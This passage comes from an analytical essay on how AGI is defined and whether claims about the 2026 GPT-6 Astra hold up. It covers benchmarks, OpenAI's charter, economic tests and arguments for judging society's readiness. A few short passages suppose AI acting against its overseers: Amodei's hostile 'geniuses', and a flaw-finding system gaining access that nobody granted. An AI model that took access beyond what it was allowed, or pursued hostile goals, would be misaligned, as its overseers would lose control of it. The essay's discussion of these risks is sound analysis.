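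Some researchers have begun to use the ten faculties as terms for describing AI systems. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper about a control layer for AI agents, uses them to show which parts of an agent the layer affects, but counts only two of the ten as measured. This falls far short of profiling a leading model against a representative sample of adults.

### Do human abilities fit machines?

Both approaches assume that abilities useful for describing people are also useful for describing machines. Psychologists can infer a person's broader abilities from tests of a few narrow skills because these are correlated in people. For example, a child who can repeat a long string of digits backwards will probably follow a complicated argument better than one who can't. These abilities need not be correlated in a computer program, which can reverse a million digits without understanding anything.

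*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for a general factor in AI systems by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as the questions. A single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation in scores across 19 models and five benchmarks. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's earlier study of 591 models put the figure at 66 percent. In people, it is usually 40 to 60 percent.

Krakauer notes that models are not independent individuals. Each new one is an attempt to improve on the last, and they learn from much of the same text, so old models do badly at everything and new ones do well. Comparing adults with toddlers would also produce a strong general factor, mostly because of their ages. The strong factor among models therefore may not mean that general intelligence is more unified in machines than in people. Ilić and Gignac thought their results showed achievement rather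 than intelligence, because the results mostly reflected acquired knowledge, with little sign of the ability to reason about new problems.

The factor may also be getting weaker. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised. But the later figure comes from only four models, and with so few, one factor could easily explain more than half the variation even if the scores were unrelated. Krakauer accepts that the data can't confirm the change.

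A strong general factor would not show that the ten domains are the right ones, and it might even be evidence against them. If models differ almost entirely along one dimension, separate scores for knowledge and reasoning add little. Desai and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks also suggests this, since the "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests ranked models in much the same order. Yet GPT-4 scored eight out of ten for knowledge and zero for reasoning on Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks, which looks like a real difference.

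The likely explanation is that these studies used different tests. The five benchmarks behind Krakauer's 90 percent cover general knowledge, mathematics, code and science, the sort of exams that every developer tries to do well on. None of them tests memory storage or hearing, where Hendrycks and colleagues found some of the biggest gaps, so we can infer little about those abilities from the evidence for a single factor. Researchers would have to give the full set of tests to many models released around the same time, and see which abilities rise and fall together, to find out whether the list of human abilities fits AI.

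### The tests available

For now, scoring a model on these abilities will depend largely on existing benchmarks, many of which are poorly suited to it. In their review of 445 articles, Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4 percent compared the results with a human baseline, so researchers would need new data to compare a model with people on most of the benchmarks. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without these, readers can't tell whether a difference of a few points between two models is due to chance.

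The choice of questions is another weakness. Among the benchmarks reviewed, 12.3 percent took their questions entirely from easily obtained data, and another 27 percent did so in part. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover. An example would be a memory test that uses only lists of words.

Bean and colleagues also found that 61.2 percent of the benchmarks measured a combination of several abilities, and they recommend testing each ability separately where possible. This supports the idea of a profile, though separate tests aren't guaranteed to measure only one ability each. A model may fail a reasoning question because it can't read the diagram. ZDNet Korea reports that this could explain some of GPT-5's low marks for visual puzzles in the reasoning domain.

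Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so it is often unclear what a score implies for practical work. Hendrycks and colleagues say their scores do not directly predict automation. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate these links. They advise testing a system on the actual job before putting it to work, whatever its profile.

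## OpenAI's economic definition and its 2026 claim of an AGI era

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI comes from its 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is based on the work a system does and doesn't mention memory, reasoning or any other mental ability.

In the charter's definition, "most" could refer to jobs, working hours or wages. Suppose AI outperformed people at all desk work but no other work, and desk workers made up 40 percent of the workforce but earned 55 percent of the wages. AI would meet the definition if we counted wages, but not if we counted workers. The charter also refers to "systems" in the plural, so on one reading, a thousand narrow programs, each the best at a single trade, could together satisfy the definition although none of them was general.

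"Economically valuable" is hard to define because AI changes the value of the work it takes over. Suppose an economy pays $100 billion a year for work, and AI becomes better than people at the part worth $55 billion. Competition then cuts the price of that part by 90 percent, to $5.5 billion, while the rest still costs $45 billion. AI outperforms humans at 55 percent of the work measured at the old prices, but at about 11 percent (5.5/50.5) measured at the new ones. Economists handle this problem by fixing prices at a base year, but the charter doesn't specify one.

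Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects more broadly in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She says the definition favours productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement. This is convincing as a criticism of a definition of intelligence, since raising a child takes intelligence but is unpaid. It matters less for predicting how AI will affect employment. OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which Johnson finds no easier to measure.

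### The Microsoft clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 to help it build AGI. Since a declaration of AGI would limit Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The $100 billion profit threshold in the leaked documents protected Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing money at the time and benchmark scores didn't count towards the threshold.

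OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft also gained rights to "post-AGI" models through 2032, so it had less to lose from a declaration. Its right to be first to use OpenAI's technology in products would still end with AGI, however. The panel would have given people outside both companies a say, but they would have needed a way to decide, and the charter's wording would not have helped them much.

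By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AGI was no longer a trigger in the agreement. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing before the launch, where a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the term no longer had contractual force and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

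Under the 2025 agreement, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have triggered a review by an outside panel and changed the terms of a very large contract. Ending that trigger removed the need for the review, along with one reason for both companies to bias their judgement. In 2026 OpenAI's president could talk about AGI without either consequence, and Siegler concludes that he was using it as a marketing term.

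### Tests of money and growth

Others in the industry have proposed economic tests that are easier to check. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later joined Microsoft, suggested giving an AI $100,000 to see whether it could make $1 million online within a few months, with only minor approvals from a human. The AI would have to find a product, deal with a manufacturer, and advertise and sell the goods. Few benchmarks require months of planning or negotiation with strangers, as this test would. Suleyman regarded a pass as a sign of "capable" AI, a stage before AGI.

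However, an AI could pass a financial test by luck. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that an AGI would be able to start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI had already been achieved, noting that Fridman had not required the company to last. Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* that Huang had in mind something like an app that succeeds instantly and fades after a couple of months. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building another Nvidia at zero.

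Suppose each of those agents had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a billion-dollar hit. About ten would succeed, and each would look like an AGI to anyone who didn't know that the other 99,990 had failed. A fair test would have to count all the attempts. There may not be any successes yet. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that such a company remains hypothetical until somebody builds one alone with an AI model, or an agent builds one by itself.

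In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "benchmark hacking" and said the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10 percent a year. One company's good fortune would not be enough to meet it. At the time, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it an interest in AGI being declared late, and such a demanding test suited that interest. The test is still a sensible way to judge AI's economic effects, because developers cannot pass it by training a model on leaked questions, but it is a slow way to judge the AI itself.

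### Whether AI does paid work

A more direct way to check whether AI systems meet OpenAI's definition is to give them tasks that people are paid to do and compare the results with those of professionals. OpenAI published such a test, GDPval, in September 2025. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include drafting a legal brief or an engineering plan. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons.

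A month later the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, based on 240 projects that freelancers had done for clients, including architecture, animation and video games. The best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of them to an acceptable standard, although on GDPval, also in late 2025, AI had come close to matching professionals. The gap shows how much the results depend on the unit of work. GDPval supplies a clear brief and asks for one piece of work, while a freelance project may involve many files and several kinds of software, and one bad mistake can ruin it. Both results are much older than Astra, so they are poor evidence of what AI can do now.

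For Astra, Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares the charter's definition with OpenAI's own figures:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating a workflow of several steps | 41.4% |

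Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent on OSWorld 2.0, seven points lower than Astra, and took about 75 minutes per task, compared with 40 for Astra. The shorter time may matter more to an employer than the higher score. None of these scores shows that Astra outperforms humans, because that would require people to do the same tasks. The scores also suggest that an employer couldn't leave Astra unsupervised with most kinds of office work.

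Brockman had set a similar standard. In the spring of 2026, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing AGI had arrived. He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. By that standard, a model that fails more than a quarter of the tasks on a computer-use test is not quite AGI, unless many people would fail them too.

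In September, Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, ran a less formal test by asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to babysit it for three hours. One chore done by an older model can't settle much, but it illustrates the difference between doing a job and doing it with the high degree of autonomy that the charter requires.

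Forecasts of when AI will take over work also depend on how the question is worded. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the full automation of labour, their median date was 2116. Jobs are made of tasks, so the wording probably explains much of this 69-year gap. The survey predates the models of 2026, and many experts would now give earlier dates.

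### Growth and interest rates

Halperin thinks financial markets offer a faster version of the growth test. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow and invest. Less saving and more borrowing both push up real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add roughly one point to real rates. If investors believed AI would soon raise growth to 10 percent a year, real rates would be near 10 percent.

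They are nowhere near that. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, but Astra's release added little to it. Halperin attributes some of the rise to large technology companies' spending on data centres and other capital, which is about 2 percent of GDP a year. Halperin also helped run a survey of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers, in which most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. That would be a big change for a rich country, but far less than Nadella's 10 percent. For the next five years, Halperin forecasts a boom like that of the early internet, but twice as fast and twice as strong.

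Share prices are a worse guide than interest rates. A real AGI could make Nvidia's shares fall by raising interest rates, which would reduce the present value of future profits, and competition might leave AI companies with thin margins however good their products were. But interest rates are also harder to interpret than Halperin suggests. He cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. He takes this to suggest that the releases disappointed investors. It might also mean the models frightened some investors into buying safe government bonds, which lowers yields. Halperin himself mentions that risk when he explains why shares are hard to interpret.

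The level of rates is better evidence than these small movements. Investors as a group do not expect explosive growth soon. They could be wrong, and even if they are right, Astra could still be AGI, because a system could have general intelligence and still raise growth slowly.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman made his claim at the press briefing on 3 September 2026. He acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", but said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. He ended by welcoming the reporters to the AGI era. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he was less definite, saying that the model that crossed most people's threshold might be Astra, the one before it or the next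 one. He also said that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, however its memory works, which is a different standard from the charter's.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on another podcast. A few weeks before that, according to HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit*, he said we were practically in the singularity, the point at which technology advances too fast for people to predict. OpenAI's official launch posts listed benchmark scores and did not use the term AGI.

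Three days later Huang dropped the qualifications and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He didn't define the term, and his earlier definitions are inconsistent. In 2023 he described AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level. In March 2026 he accepted Fridman's definition, which was based on a billion-dollar company. In August, according to Xataka's *Para Jensen Huang, "la AGI ha llegado" con GPT-6 Astra*, he told investors that AGI had been achieved "for many tasks", which is close to a contradiction because AGI is meant to be general.

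Huang also had money at stake. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's Texas data centre, who had called its location "the birthplace of AGI". The article says that none of this makes the claim false. Nvidia's shares fell by 2 percent on the next day of trading, while shares in CoreWeave, a data centre company closely tied to OpenAI, rose by 15 percent.

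On the same day as Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. His argument depends on what the models can do and how well people can control them, so it doesn't rely on the term AGI.

### The replies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and accused Huang of trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he accepted that Astra had made progress in areas such as programming, but thought it fell short of the usual definitions.

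Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, and if AGI has to match every human cognitive ability, one such failure is enough to rule Astra out. But it would hardly matter under the charter's definition, because nobody pays for most of what eight-year-olds can do. Walsh and Brockman could therefore agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Rebecca Johnson rejected the claim because she thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by.

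Forrester, a research and consulting firm, partly agreed with Brockman. Its analysts classed Astra as an early form of competent AGI because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that they also acknowledged that what Astra learns lasts only for a session, that its collaboration is still unreliable, and that their classification assumes close supervision. A system that needs close supervision is not "highly autonomous", so Forrester's definition of AGI is in this respect weaker than OpenAI's own, and its verdict supports OpenAI less than it first appears to.

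### Astra and the older tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which runs the field's annual conference, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) covers tests involving conversation, exams, game playing, scientific discovery, robots and self-driving cars. The coffee test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In the robot student test, it has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. To pass the Lovelace test, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, it must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

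The Society sorted the evidence into direct tests of Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which it found nothing comparable. It concluded that the published evidence did not yet establish that Astra was AGI. Diario TI notes that a missing result is different from a failure. Nobody had published a coffee test of Astra, so it was unknown whether Astra could direct a robot around a kitchen.

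Its entries for the Turing test and the Lovelace test relied on earlier GPT models. This is a reasonable stopgap because a newer model is usually better at most things, but it is not always safe. GPT-5 fooled fewer judges than GPT-4.5, although its judges had longer to question it.

It can also be unclear which system a claim is about. For example, OpenAI's internal model, not Astra, produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Even Astra's own results may describe a slightly different system from the one people use. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it, and OpenAI warns that the model may behave differently in ChatGPT than in its evaluations. "Astra is AGI" could refer to the trained model alone, the model with its memory and tools, or the product that customers buy. "OpenAI has AGI" is a different claim, and the internal model would count towards it.

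### The Marcus-Brundage tasks

The AGI Society's comparison includes ten tasks from a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, took the tasks from two of Marcus's essays. In shortened form, they are:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters.
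3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help.
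9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs a 20/22, or about 91 percent, chance of winning to break even, so he was very confident.

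Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten. Astra has plausibly made at least some progress on two. It learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3, although those are much simpler than most commercial games. OpenAI also used it to turn the Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check, although this doesn't show that it could do the same for any proof. The tests involving films, novels and obituaries would have to be run before anyone could say whether Astra meets them.

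The list is useful because it is specific and because its authors fixed it before either knew what Astra would do. However, it is too hard as a test of AGI. Roytburg presents it as a way to make a well-educated adult's ability tangible, but hardly any well-educated adults can write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. A reader of Marcus and Brundage objected that tasks 7, 8 and 9 were verging on superintelligence, and Forrester makes a similar complaint. A system that could do everything on the list except those three would score seven, so a machine exactly as capable as a typical graduate would fail.

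In another way, the list is too lenient. The bet requires that there "exist AI systems" that can do eight of the tasks, so one system could write the code, another the legal briefs and a third the novels. That makes sense for a bet about the whole field's progress, but not for deciding whether a single model such as Astra is general.

Forrester also points out that Marcus had helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain definition before he turned to the ten tasks in his reply to Huang. The tasks predate the definition, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. But he had a bet on those tasks when he used them to judge Astra. His stake is tiny compared with Nvidia's $30 billion, but critics' interests deserve scrutiny as well as sellers'.

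### An audit of definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper by J. E. Aguilera Briones, proposes a framework called DAF-AGI for judging whether a definition of AGI is fit to settle a public dispute. The framework grades a definition on five criteria and then audits who controls the definition. The grades are ordinal, so they rank definitions without measuring how far apart they are.

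Much of the work is making hidden assumptions explicit. An assessor who reads "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" has to ask which humans and which tasks the author means, and under what conditions of access and effort. As part of the audit, the assessor also asks questions about power: who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets the definition, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by a company with a stake in the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a standard may be technically sound, but other people have good reason not to rely on it alone.

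Aguilera Briones tested the framework on the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Whether the claim held depended on what each family of definitions counts as achieving AGI.

| Family | What counts as the achievement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on tasks | Passes |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence on labour |
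| Capability ontology | A place in a scheme of capabilities | Does not pass |
| Psychometric | A profile of mental abilities | Does not pass |
| Skill acquisition | Efficiency of learning | Does not pass |
| Deflationary | None | Refuses a yes-or-no answer |

The claim satisfies only one family of AGI definitions, and Aguilera Briones thinks part of its appeal comes from mixing two. It uses the psychometric definition's "well-educated adult", which makes it sound demanding, but requires success only at "many" tasks rather than across the whole range of abilities.

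This result is useful mainly as an illustration. One person chose the definitions, graded them and applied them to his own simplified version of a claim. Nobody has checked whether a second assessor would give the same grades. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, so a new assessment might change some verdicts. The skill-acquisition verdict, for example, relied on a best competition score of 24 percent on ARC-AGI puzzles.

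The audit is easier to reuse because it needs facts about institutions rather than grades. The charter's definition does poorly on it. OpenAI wrote the definition and has a strong interest in how people apply it, since it sells AI systems and, according to HotNews, is preparing to list its shares. A claim that AGI has arrived may attract investors and customers, but a company that said it had built AGI might also attract stricter regulation.

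Certification is weaker now that no expert panel has to verify a declaration of AGI. Outsiders such as ARC Prize can test the models, but none of their tests measures "most economically valuable work", and OpenAI does not have to accept their conclusions.

Nobody outside OpenAI controls changes to the definition either. The charter's text has stayed the same, but the company's leaders have moved between describing AGI as a system that outperforms people at work, one that is smarter than people, one that learns from users, and a "spiritual concept". OpenAI has not settled how to apply the charter's definition, so a government that wanted to use it in a law would have to choose a list of jobs and a base year, find people to compare the machine with, and appoint someone to judge the result who neither sells AI nor has a contract that depends on the answer.

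## The argument for judging society's maturity instead

Even if everyone agreed on a test of AGI, a government would still have to decide what to do when a machine passed it. Some writers therefore think it is more useful to test society. They want to judge its maturity, meaning the fitness of its institutions, rules and habits to handle powerful AI safely and fairly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

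1. AI is becoming very capable, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.
2. The outcome will depend largely on who controls AI and what they use it for.
3. Laws, regulators, markets and company boards determine much of this.
4. We are less sure that these institutions can cope than that very capable AI is coming.
5. Therefore the more informative question is whether the institutions can cope.

Supporters seldom state the fourth premise, but the conclusion needs it, because someone who doubts that AI will get much better has more to learn from testing AI than from judging society's maturity. People who expect a flood will learn more from inspecting their town's flood wall than from arguing over whether to call the flood "major". But they also need to know roughly how high the water will rise to judge whether the wall is high enough.

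### From Sagan to Ord

In the late 1970s the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote about "technological adolescence", the stage at which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself and may lack the wisdom not to. In Cosmic Search, a magazine about the search for extraterrestrial life, he argued that a single message from space would show that a civilisation can survive this stage. He and his colleagues estimated that our galaxy contains about a million technical civilisations, but any such estimate depends on how long civilisations last. If one appeared each year and each survived for a million years, about a million would exist at any time. If each destroyed itself after a century, there would be about a hundred. This argument treats survival as the test of maturity, so it does little to help a civilisation judge its chances in advance.

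In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more exact account of what a civilisation might lack. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. No government could have kept the method secret for long, and sooner or later people would have used it on cities.

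His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

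- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop a person or small group from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Suppose that 100 million people had the training to make a devastating weapon cheaply, and that one in a million of them wanted to use it. A hundred people would try. If the police stopped 99 percent of them, we should still expect about one to succeed. Policing that works well enough against burglary would fall far short here, because a single success would be devastating. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

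Toby Ord, another philosopher, writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity's power has grown enormously while its wisdom has hardly grown. He compares humanity to an adolescent whose strength and desires have outgrown self-control. In an extract reproduced in the blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he says that risk increases with the gap between our power and our wisdom. Measuring that gap would require measuring our wisdom as well as our power.

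### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies this idea to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He opens the essay with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask the aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei believes humanity is about to gain almost unimaginable power, and that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to use it.

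Before he discusses the risks, however, he defines "powerful AI", mainly by capability. Powerful AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, use a computer as a remote worker does, and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. AI has since met at least one of his conditions by proving previously unproved theorems.

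Amodei sums up the definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million such geniuses appeared in about 2027. They might have hostile goals, or follow the orders of a terrorist or dictator. Even if they were peaceful, they could cause mass unemployment, and so much new technology in a few years could destabilise society in ways nobody has foreseen.

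Amodei needs the definition because he judges institutions against a particular level of AI. Dictators, for example, have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse an order. Fully autonomous weapons could remove that safeguard without any change in the law. He also thinks the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution. Sorting through so many recordings used to be impractical, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. The same law therefore protects people less as AI improves, so nobody can judge whether it is adequate without knowing what AI can do.

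In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) complains that the essay later stops distinguishing powerful AI from "boring" AI, which is everything else. Readers who see only excerpts may want the same strict rules for both. This is another reason to keep measuring capability, because we can't apply a rule only to powerful AI without some way to identify it. For surveillance, the relevant ability would be interpreting recorded speech cheaply and accurately.

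### Capability and power

A capable system's achievements also depend on what people let it do. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan distinguish a system's capability, or how well it solves the tasks set for it, from its power, or its ability to change its environment. They point out that Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes both. Proving a theorem is a capability, but ordering materials or directing experiments requires somebody to give the system money and authority. The definition therefore partly describes the society around the system.

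They make a similar point about OpenAI's economic definition. Whether an AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, and no laboratory test of the model can show that.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that building AGI would not be a milestone. They expect it to have neither the unmistakable arrival nor the immediate effect of the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb. Electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy because firms had to find good uses for them, retrain workers and reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take as long. If so, an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

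In describing a well-prepared society, they emphasise its ability to use AI productively, through things like training and the adoption of cloud computing, while Amodei worries more about its ability to restrain AI and the people who control it. A country could be very good at one and bad at the other.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case is weakest where it assumes that people will keep deciding how much power AI has. A system good enough at finding flaws in software might gain access that nobody had given it. They reply that businesses have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation should add to those reasons. This is plausible when mistakes harm the business itself, but less so when they harm other people. Kapoor and Narayanan also want early warning of recursive self-improvement, which they note definitions of AGI do not capture. So even they would act on some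 measurements of capability, though not on a judgment that AGI had been reached.

### Building AGI too early

Duignan (2026), in *Chapter 8 AGI-ism*, goes further, arguing that it makes little sense to build AGI in societies organised as ours are. He calls the opposite belief "AGI-ism". He asks us to imagine lions deciding to build robot lions smarter and stronger than themselves. We would expect other lions to demand robust assurances first, especially if some lion experts were raising the alarm. Duignan thinks almost everyone would agree that human societies are far from "AI-ready", yet he says a small group has begun to reshape the world without consulting the rest of us.

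He suggests that some developers carry on because they believe machines will inevitably replace people, and that others doubt humans can manage the world well on their own. Most people have had no chance to question these beliefs. He proposes public discussions, including citizens' assemblies, in which AI developers would have to explain why AGI is a good idea and what everyone else would gain from it.

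Calling AGI premature implies that a society could one day be ready for it. Duignan leaves it to these discussions to describe an AI-ready society, so nobody can yet say when to stop waiting. Societies also learn to manage many technologies by using them. Most of the rules of the road, for example, came after the car. This works only if people can recover from the early mistakes, and Ord fears that with some technologies they can't. Whether AGI is premature therefore depends on how bad the first serious mistake is likely to be, which depends partly on what the machines can do.

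Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, has a general explanation for why a society might be unready, which he calls civilisational inadequacy. A society can fail to solve a problem even when some of its members know the solution and most would benefit from it. His book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives three causes: decision-makers may gain nothing by getting the decision right, the people who know the answer may be unable to convince them, or everyone may be stuck in a situation that nobody can improve by acting alone.

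A race between AI companies could leave them stuck with an outcome that is worse for all of them. Suppose two companies can each rush out a new model or spend a year testing it. If both test, each gains 3 units of whatever it cares about, and if both rush, each gains 2. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 2 instead of 3. Cleverer executives would make the same choice. A fine of 2 units for rushing would change it, because each company would then do better by testing, whatever the other did. This is a good reason to assess institutions as well as the intentions of the people in them.

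But civilisations don't fail at everything. Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly thanks to treaties, and that nobody has used one in war since 1945. Examining whether civilisation can handle a particular problem is more informative than judging it inadequate in general.

### Intelligence as a value judgement

Another argument for looking at society does not depend on how dangerous AI is or how fast it improves. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) starts from the idea that intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. When we call a behaviour intelligent, we both describe it and approve of it. Anyone who designs a test of intelligence therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having, and this is a political and social choice even when it looks technical.

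Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find these choices in many well-known definitions, including OpenAI's, which emphasizes economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues left physical tasks out of their levels of AGI without explaining why, although such tasks seem no harder to measure. Legg and Hutter's formula rewards an agent for achieving goals, whether or not the goals are good. By that standard, a machine that filled the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent. A test that gave credit for questioning a bad goal would encourage developers to build a different kind of machine.

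Even a scale that looks descriptive can influence what people build. Morris and colleagues modelled their levels of AGI on the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. The engineers who wrote that scale said they wanted to simplify communication, but critics argue that it also promoted a single vision of transport, in which progress means more automation. The levels of AGI might likewise promote a single vision of AI.

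Blili-Hamelin and colleagues therefore want the people whom AI affects to help decide what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building. This makes sense for some parts of testing but not others. Doctors and patients can reasonably disagree about how high blood pressure must be to count as a disease, because they may weigh the risk of a stroke against the drawbacks of treatment differently, but their opinions don't affect the reading itself. Similarly, the public could help decide whether an AGI must be able to look after a child, but not whether a given model remembers yesterday's conversation.

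The argument also supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn by writers from Sagan to Amodei. It gives us a reason to ask who chose a test and whom the choice favours, but it doesn't show that testing institutions is more informative than testing machines.

### Human parity as a target

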